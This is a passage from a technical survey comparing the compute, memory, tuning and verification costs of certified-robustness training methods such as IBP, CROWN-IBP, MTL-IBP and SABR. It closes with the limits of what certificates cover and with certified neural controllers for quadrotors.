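| MNIST, 3 convolutions, 64 to 128 filters | 1,032 | 3,649 | 160,794 | 156 |
| CIFAR-10, 2 convolutions, 8 and 16 filters | 734 | 1,148 | 2,372 | 3 |
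| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutions, 32 to 64 filters | 1,407 | 4,137 | 51,145 | 36 |

On the slowest MNIST network, training took 17 minutes with IBP, an hour with CROWN-IBP and almost two days with the polytope method, or 156 times as long as IBP. If IBP takes about twice as long as ordinary training, the polytope method would take around 300 times as long as ordinary training in this worst case. On the smallest CIFAR-10 network, however, the polytope method took only three times as long as IBP.

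CROWN-IBP took only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as IBP, mainly because it needs 11 passes per step only during the ramp-up. For the MNIST networks in the table, training lasted 100 epochs: one of ordinary training, 60 of ramp-up, and 39 at the full radius. In units of one ordinary epoch, the totals are

$$\text{IBP: } 1 + 99 \times 2 = 199, \qquad \text{CROWN-IBP: } 1 + 60 \times 11 + 39 \times 2 = 739.$$

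The predicted ratio is 3.7, and the largest MNIST network came close at 3.5. The ratio was lower on the smaller networks, probably because they leave part of the graphics card idle, so the extra computation adds little time. Zhang and colleagues also mention that CROWN-IBP uses the hardware more fully than IBP.

Full CROWN is still very slow on newer hardware. Balauca and colleagues' figures for CNN5 imply that it takes about 175 times as long as IBP.

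### Schedules

A method that uses little compute per step can still use a lot in total if it needs many steps. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues followed the IBP recipe on CIFAR-10 and trained for 3,200 epochs on 32 cores of Google's TPU accelerators. They later repeated their best CROWN-IBP runs on four RTX 2080 Ti cards, and certified accuracy was within about half a percentage point of the original. On that hardware, training their largest CIFAR-10 network took 25 hours with CROWN-IBP and 11 hours with IBP.

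After the changes to initialisation, batch normalisation and regularisation by Shi and colleagues, schedules became much shorter. These are typical lengths now:

| Benchmark | Epochs | Of which ramp-up |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 70 | 20 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 160 | 80 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 240–260 | 80–120 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 160 | 80 |
| Downscaled ImageNet | 80 | 20 |

Going from 3,200 epochs to 160 cuts computation by a factor of 20, more than the difference between IBP and a method with a ten-step attack. With the schedules in the table, training on a single GPU took De Palma roughly 5 hours for CIFAR-10 and 4 days for downscaled ImageNet.

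Adversarial training can use even shorter schedules. De Palma trained most of his teachers for only 30 epochs with a ten-step attack. This takes as much computation as $30 \times 11 = 330$ ordinary epochs, about the same as 160 epochs of IBP at two passes per step, so IBP's lower computation per step doesn't reduce the total here. If 30 epochs were also enough for ordinary training, 160 epochs of IBP would take about ten times as much computation as ordinary training, even though each step takes only twice as much.

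Adversarial training with a single attack step takes even less compute, with two passes per training step, the same as IBP. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024), which applies losses such as MTL-IBP to this kind of training, notes that work on single-step adversarial training usually combines deeper networks with shorter schedules to keep training times low. Certified training would look slow next to such a baseline, but much of the difference would come from the schedule.

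### Memory

During training, the program must keep every layer's values until it has computed the gradient. IBP keeps two numbers per neuron instead of one, so it needs about twice as much memory for these values. An attack with more steps takes more time but hardly any more memory, because the program can discard the values from one step before starting the next.

CROWN-IBP without loss fusion also needs a coefficient for each neuron and each wrong class. The hidden layers of CNN7 have about 230,000 neurons on CIFAR-10. With nine wrong classes and a batch of 128 images, the coefficients take about 1.1 gigabytes in 32-bit precision. On Tiny ImageNet, the same network has about 820,000 hidden neurons and there are 199 wrong classes:

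$$820{,}000 \times 199 \times 128 \times 4 \text{ bytes} \approx 84 \text{ gigabytes}.$$

That is more memory than most accelerators have, even before counting the values IBP stores. This helps explain why Xu and colleagues needed loss fusion on Tiny ImageNet. With fusion, the coefficients take about 0.4 gigabytes.

Zhang and colleagues found that even on a small, four-layer MNIST network, the polytope method used four times as much memory as CROWN-IBP and took eight times as long. On some networks they had to reduce the batch size to fit training in memory. IBP and the methods that combine it with attacks need less memory, and *CTBENCH* trained all its networks for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 on a single RTX 2080 Ti, which has 11 gigabytes.

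### Training the teacher

Training times for distillation methods can leave out a large part of the work. During student training, the teacher adds only one forward pass per step. But someone has to train the teacher first, and the usual teacher uses a ten-step attack. We can estimate both parts for CC-Dist from the schedules of De Palma, again in units of one ordinary epoch:

| Benchmark, radius | Student: epochs × passes | Teacher: epochs × passes |
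|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 160 × 10 = 1,600 | 30 × 11 = 330 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 260 × 3 = 780 | 30 × 11 = 330 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 160 × 3 = 480 | 100 × 11 = 1,100 |
| Downscaled ImageNet, 1/255 | 80 × 3 = 240 | 30 × 11 = 330 |

On CIFAR-10, training the teacher adds about a fifth to the computation at 2/255 and about two fifths at 8/255. On the two larger datasets, training the teacher takes more computation than training the student, and more than twice as much on Tiny ImageNet. These figures exclude teachers that were trained but rejected because their students did worse.

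One teacher can serve many students, which spreads out the compute used to train it. Melis and colleagues avoided most of the teacher training by using networks that *CTBENCH* had already trained and released. Their AD-CERT run on Tiny ImageNet took 25 hours, but training its teacher had taken another 28 hours on a different GPU.

### Tuning

Finding good settings takes far more computation than a single training run. Kaulen and colleagues report how long their automated searches for CNN7 took. Each search ran on one H100, a much faster GPU than those used in the earlier measurements.

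| Benchmark, radius | IBP (hours) | SABR (hours) | MTL-IBP (hours) | CROWN-IBP (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 51.2 | 104.2 | 117.2 | 140.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 95.7 | 226.8 | 236.7 | 318.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 158.8 | 296.9 | 340.3 | 457.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 757.7 | 1,494.9 | 1,576.5 | 1,568.0 |

These hours include both training and estimating each network's certified accuracy with quick bounds. The paper does not state whether they cover all three searches of 100 trials each or only one. If they cover all three, the average trial on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took 19 minutes with IBP, 47 minutes with MTL-IBP and 64 minutes with CROWN-IBP. If they cover only one, these averages are three times as long.

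The ratios between the methods' training times do not depend on this. MTL-IBP took 2.1 to 2.5 times as long as IBP, and CROWN-IBP took 2.1 to 3.3 times as long. CROWN-IBP was the slowest method on CIFAR-10, where it ran without loss fusion. The search could also keep the linear bounds in the loss until the end of training.

The searches in the table took about 7,900 GPU-hours in total, or 11 months on a single GPU, and three times that if the hours are for one search each. Running a 300-trial search increases the compute needed for training far more than choosing a method with a ten-step attack over IBP. Certified training requires tuning its own settings in addition to those of ordinary training.

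Search time grew with network size, but more slowly than the amount of arithmetic. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the IBP search took 75 hours for a CNN7 with half the standard number of filters and 164 hours for one with twice the standard number. Doubling the filters roughly quadruples the multiplications in most convolutional layers, but the search took only 1.7 times as long as for the standard network.

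A shorter search saves computation but can miss good settings. Kaulen and colleagues measured progress by the area under the Pareto front, which grows as the search finds networks with better clean and certified accuracy. Going from 50 to 100 trials per search increased this area by only 0.6% for IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but by 9% for SABR on Tiny ImageNet.

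## Verification cost and the limits of scale

Verifying a certified network can take far longer than training it. The losses that combine attacks with interval bounds are unsound, so a verifier has to provide the proof, and it needs branch and bound for many test images.

### Hours per network

Kaulen and colleagues ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on a selection of networks from each method's Pareto front, using H100 GPUs and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, verification took 1,315 hours for ten MTL-IBP networks and 226 hours for eleven IBP networks.

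| Benchmark, radius | Method | Networks | Total hours | Hours per network | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 11 | 226 | 21 | 7 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 10 | 752 | 75 | 27 |
| | SABR | 11 | 1,590 | 145 | 52 |
| | MTL-IBP | 10 | 1,315 | 131 | 47 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 13 | 494 | 38 | 14 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 8 | 202 | 25 | 9 |
| | SABR | 12 | 518 | 43 | 16 |
| | MTL-IBP | 12 | 391 | 33 | 12 |
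| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 9 | 408 | 45 | 16 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 5 | 210 | 42 | 15 |
| | SABR | 7 | 888 | 127 | 46 |
| | MTL-IBP | 2 | 208 | 104 | 37 |

In the same study, training an MTL-IBP network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took between 47 minutes and 2.4 hours, depending on how one reads the reported search times. Verification therefore took roughly 55 to 170 times as long as training.

A small share of the images takes up nearly all of this time. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the time limit per image from 1,000 seconds to 100, the total for MTL-IBP fell from about 1,310 hours to 208, and the total for SABR from 1,585 to 227. They describe the saving as more than tenfold, but these totals fell by a factor of six to seven. For MTL-IBP, the average per image fell by about 40 seconds. The shorter limit can save at most 900 seconds on any image, so at least 4.4% of the images must have run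 past 100 seconds. At most 7.5% did, because each of them used the full 100 seconds under the shorter limit and the average over all images was 7.5 seconds. These images account for at least 93% of the original MTL-IBP total.

The shorter time limit barely changed the front. On Tiny ImageNet, preserving the front required a limit of 250 seconds, which only roughly halved the verification time.

De Palma used a limit of 600 seconds per image on older GPUs. Verification took under 8 hours for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. For downscaled ImageNet it took about 12 days, three times as long as training, or about 21 seconds for each of the 50,000 evaluation images. An adversarially trained network would take much longer to verify. For the CIFAR-10 teacher at 2/255, about 70% of the images were still undecided after 600 seconds, so verifying it on the full test set would take around seven weeks.

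### Why the smaller radius takes longer

One might expect a smaller box to be easier to verify, but on CIFAR-10 the newer methods took three to four times as long at 2/255 as at 8/255. The images that need branch and bound are those that withstand the attack but that quick bounds cannot certify. Kaulen and colleagues measured both accuracies for networks that they retrained with published settings. The difference is the share of images left for branch and bound:

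| Method | Left at 2/255 (%) | Left at 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| CROWN-IBP | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| SABR | 17.8 | 4.3 |
| MTL-IBP | 18.7 | 5.7 |

At 8/255, all four methods rely heavily on interval bounds during training, so quick bounds are enough to resolve most images. At 2/255, SABR and MTL-IBP rely little on interval bounds, which preserves clean accuracy but means that many more images need branch and bound.

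The extra time raises certified accuracy more at the smaller radius. For the original MTL-IBP networks, branch and bound raised it from 51.35% to 63.24% at 2/255, but only from 34.64% to 35.44% at 8/255. Verification time depends on more than the radius. On MNIST at 0.3, two MTL-IBP networks averaged 55 seconds per image even with a limit of 300 seconds, more than any network in the first table.

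### The case for cheap verification

Kaulen and colleagues argue that researchers should aim for networks that take little computation to verify, rather than use ever longer time limits to certify a few more images. Long limits restrict the field to groups with large computing clusters, and short limits are enough to show which methods are better. They still recommend long limits for final published results, because certified accuracy keeps rising with the limit.

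Their argument is stronger for networks in use than for benchmarks, because every new input needs its own proof, while a benchmark's test set has to be verified only once per network. De Palma acknowledges that branch and bound is too slow to do this in real time. Interval bounds are fast enough for many applications, but relying on quick bounds lowers certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the best of the four retrained networks reached 54% with CROWN alone, about 11 points below the best result with branch and bound. Tuning the networks for quick bounds might close part of that gap.

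### Depth and width

IBP training takes only about twice as much computation per step as ordinary training, so training time alone does not explain why certified networks are small. Larger networks have gained little certified accuracy, which is a bigger obstacle than training time.

Depth is a problem because interval bounds loosen at every layer. In the random linear networks that Mao and colleagues analysed, the ratio of the optimal radius to the interval radius was about 0.056 for two layers with 500 neurons between them. With six layers of this width, the ratio is at most $0.056^3$, or about 0.00018, so the interval box is more than 5,000 times wider than the optimal box. Increasing the width loosens the bounds much less, since quadrupling it only halves the ratio.

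Training has to tighten loose bounds, and deeper networks need more tightening. In CIFAR-10 experiments, certified accuracy peaked at seven layers. The trained networks' bounds became looser as depth increased to that point, then tighter in deeper networks as accuracy fell. This suggests that tightening the bounds removed useful computation from the deeper networks.

Mao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why networks need enough width. Suppose that images with $d$ values really vary in only $k$ directions. A linear layer with $k$ neurons can then store each image, and a second layer can reconstruct it perfectly. But a box around the image does not survive this compression. If the $k$ directions are random and $d$ is very large, interval bounds multiply the radius by about

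$$\frac{2k}{\pi},$$

while even the smallest possible box is wider than the input box by a factor of about $\sqrt{2k/\pi}$. For $k = 100$, these factors are 64 and 8. With $d$ neurons, the layer could simply copy the image and the box would not grow at all.

In practice, extra width helps, but only slightly. These are some of the certified accuracies that Mao and colleagues measured with versions of CNN7:

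| Benchmark, radius | Method | Standard width (%) | Wider network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | SABR | 93.38 | 93.85 (4 times as wide) |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP-R | 60.87 | 62.03 (twice as wide) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 34.12 | 34.95 (twice as wide) |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 21.21 | 21.36 (twice as wide) |

Better tuning helped far more on Tiny ImageNet, where Kaulen and colleagues reached 28.86% with SABR at the standard width.

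Kaulen and colleagues also compared architectures on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with a verification limit of 300 seconds. The double-width CNN7 did very well, but standard CNN7s made up more than half of SABR's combined front, and a five-layer network was on the fronts of MTL-IBP and CROWN-IBP. The short limit may have favoured smaller networks. Increasing the width from half to double the standard raised the average verification time by a factor of 1.5 to 1.9 for IBP, CROWN-IBP and SABR, but lowered it slightly for MTL-IBP.

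### Classes and image size

Adding classes barely affects the time needed to compute interval bounds, since only the last layer grows. However, a verifier has to prove a separate margin for every wrong class. Larger images also add neurons to every convolutional layer, so CNN7 has more than three times as many hidden neurons on Tiny ImageNet as on CIFAR-10.

Both increases raise memory use during branch and bound. Kaulen and colleagues processed as many subproblems at once as their GPU allowed. For CNN7, this was 1,024 on CIFAR-10 but only 16 on Tiny ImageNet, where each subproblem also takes more computation.

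Downscaled ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels, is the largest dataset on which the methods compared here have produced certified networks. At a radius of 1/255, CC-Dist certifies about 14% of the images. Full-size images of 224 by 224 pixels have 12 times as many input values. A faster verifier could raise that 14% only up to the network's true robust accuracy, which is at most 18% because AutoAttack succeeds on the rest. Certifying more than 18% would require a network with higher robust accuracy, but making a network provable takes capacity it could otherwise use for classification. CC-Dist's adversarially trained teacher has the same architecture as the certified network, and its clean accuracy is about 12 points higher.

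### Faster bounds for larger networks

*Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) presents Scepter, a system that can compute linear bounds for much larger networks than CNN7. A general bounding program must determine at each step which coefficients are zero, which ones repeat, and how to store the result. The CPU does this work while the GPU sits idle. But for a given architecture, these patterns are mostly the same whatever the weights or the input region, so Scepter works them out once and generates a program that does only the remaining arithmetic. In exact arithmetic, its bounds are identical to those of the general program.

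Scepter computed DeepPoly bounds on an 80 GB A100 GPU for a ResNet50 with 2.94 million neurons and a VGG-16 with 13.6 million. The neuron counts match a ResNet50 for 32×32-pixel images and a VGG-16 for 224×224-pixel images. None of the other DeepPoly programs tested handled a network larger than a ResNet34 with 968,000 neurons. α,β-CROWN ran out of memory on the ResNet50 and out of time on the VGG-16.

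The speedup is smaller on large networks. Compared with auto_LiRPA, the library that many certified training methods use, Scepter was faster by these factors:

| Bounds | Under 10,000 neurons | 10,000–100,000 neurons | 100,000–1 million neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 8.5 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| CROWN-IBP | 17.3 | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| IBP | 25.7 | 8.7 | 5.0 |

CNN7 is in the last column. On VGG-16, Scepter computed interval bounds only 1.2 times as fast as auto_LiRPA. This would make sense if Scepter mainly reduces waiting time, because arithmetic takes up a larger share of the total time in a large network.

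Singh and colleagues measured how fast the bounds can be computed on fixed networks, and did not train any networks for certification. Since the generated program works with any weights, it might also speed up training, where the weights change at every step but the architecture does not. Scepter's bounds are as loose as those of any other DeepPoly program and get looser with depth, so the bounds it computes for a VGG-16 may be too loose to be useful.

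α,β-CROWN supports Transformers, the architecture behind language models, but a language model with several billion weights is hundreds of times larger than CNN7. The usual threat model also fits text poorly, because it allows a small change to every input value, and replacing a word is not that kind of change. De Palma, whose benchmarks are all image datasets, expects other kinds of data, such as text, to bring their own difficulties.

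### What a certificate covers

Even a perfect verifier would prove only the property it was given. Cullen, Montague and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025) that certified robustness does not yet amount to security, and they worry that the word "guarantee" will lead users to expect more protection than a certificate provides.

Cullen and colleagues mainly argue that a certificate for a new input shows that the predicted class stays the same nearby, but not that it is correct. A classifier that gives the same answer for every input would be certified everywhere and still be useless. An attacker may also be able to change an image enough that the network misclassifies it and the verifier certifies the wrong class. Cullen and colleagues conclude that a certificate by itself gives no information about whether someone has tampered with the input.

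That conclusion is too strong if the attacker must stay within the certified radius $\epsilon$. As Wong and Kolter showed, a verifier cannot certify an adversarial example within $\epsilon$ of a correctly classified image, because the box around the example contains the original image, which the network classifies differently. A wrong answer can be certified only if the network misclassified the original image or the attacker went beyond $\epsilon$.

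But real attackers can go beyond $\epsilon$. At a radius of 2/255, changing a single colour value by three brightness steps leaves the box. Cullen and colleagues also show that a certificate in one norm may imply little about another. For a CIFAR-10 image, the box of radius 2/255 contains some changes with a Euclidean length of up to 0.43, but it contains all changes only up to a length of 0.008, because a longer change could be concentrated in one value. Rotations are not covered either. De Palma makes a similar point and adds that certified accuracy on a test set may not carry over to images from a very different source.

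Certificates might even help an attacker, since someone who can see the certified radius knows to search for adversarial examples outside it. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to trusted users.

They accept that partial protection is better than none, but expect it to make users neglect other defences. They support this prediction mainly by comparison with privacy guarantees. The prediction is a reason to describe certificates carefully, but it does not show that the proofs are wrong or useless.

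### Learned controllers

The objection is weaker when the input set has a physical meaning. A drone controller receives measurements such as position, speed and tilt, and engineers can often state the range in which it has to work. The property to prove concerns how the drone moves, so there is no correct label to guess. One proof can also cover a range of states, so the controller does not need a new proof for every measurement.

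Neural network controllers usually have few inputs, so a verifier can divide the input range into small boxes and bound the network on each. This is infeasible for a CIFAR-10 image, where halving the range of every input value would create $2^{3072}$ boxes. Singh and colleagues tested this approach on 80 stability properties of a neural controller for a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. With DeepPoly bounds from Scepter, the program settled all 80 within 19 seconds each, processing a median of more than six million boxes per second. With auto_LiRPA, it settled only 12 within 25 seconds. On 36 safety problems from other control systems, it solved 33 with Scepter and 32 with auto_LiRPA.

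Certified training can also produce such a proof directly. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, trained a quadrotor controller with CROWN-style bounds in the loss. The quadrotor's state has ten numbers: three each for position, velocity and orientation, and one for thrust. The goal is contraction, which means any two paths of the quadrotor move closer together at an exponential rate. A second network learns how to measure the distance between states, and both networks have only two hidden layers of 32 neurons.

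The drone's dynamics are contracting throughout a region if a state-dependent 10 by 10 matrix satisfies an eigenvalue condition everywhere in that region. The training program bounds each entry of the matrix over the region and must then show that every matrix within those bounds satisfies the condition. Checking all combinations of upper and lower bounds would require testing $2^{100}$ matrices, but a known theorem reduces this to $2^{10}$, or 1,024. The loss is zero only if all of them pass, so a loss of zero proves that the dynamics are contracting throughout the region, and no separate verification is needed.

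The bounds depend on how the matrix is written, for the same reason that interval bounds lost the cancellation in the small example network. Harapanahalli and colleagues give a single-state example in which the condition is that a certain quantity never exceeds zero. Interval arithmetic on the usual formula gives the range $[-5.75, 1.5]$, which does not prove the condition. Factoring the same formula differently gives $[-5, 0]$, which does.

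Training started on a small region and enlarged it each time the loss reached zero. The final region covers positions within 10 metres of the origin in each direction, speeds of up to 5 metres per second along each axis, and roll and pitch angles of up to 22.5 degrees. The whole process took 644 seconds on a desktop computer with an RTX 3070 graphics card.

This guarantee holds only for the mathematical model of the drone, and only while the drone stays inside the region, which the proof does not ensure. In simulations, some paths left the region, though the controller brought them back. Harapanahalli and colleagues give a simple test for whether a drone starting at a given point is guaranteed to stay close enough to a planned path. For a drone hovering at the centre of the region, the test covers a starting error of only about 6 centimetres if everything else is exact. A more precise calculation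 might cover more. The researchers leave it to future work to ensure that the drone stays in the region and to limit the control inputs to what the motors can deliver.
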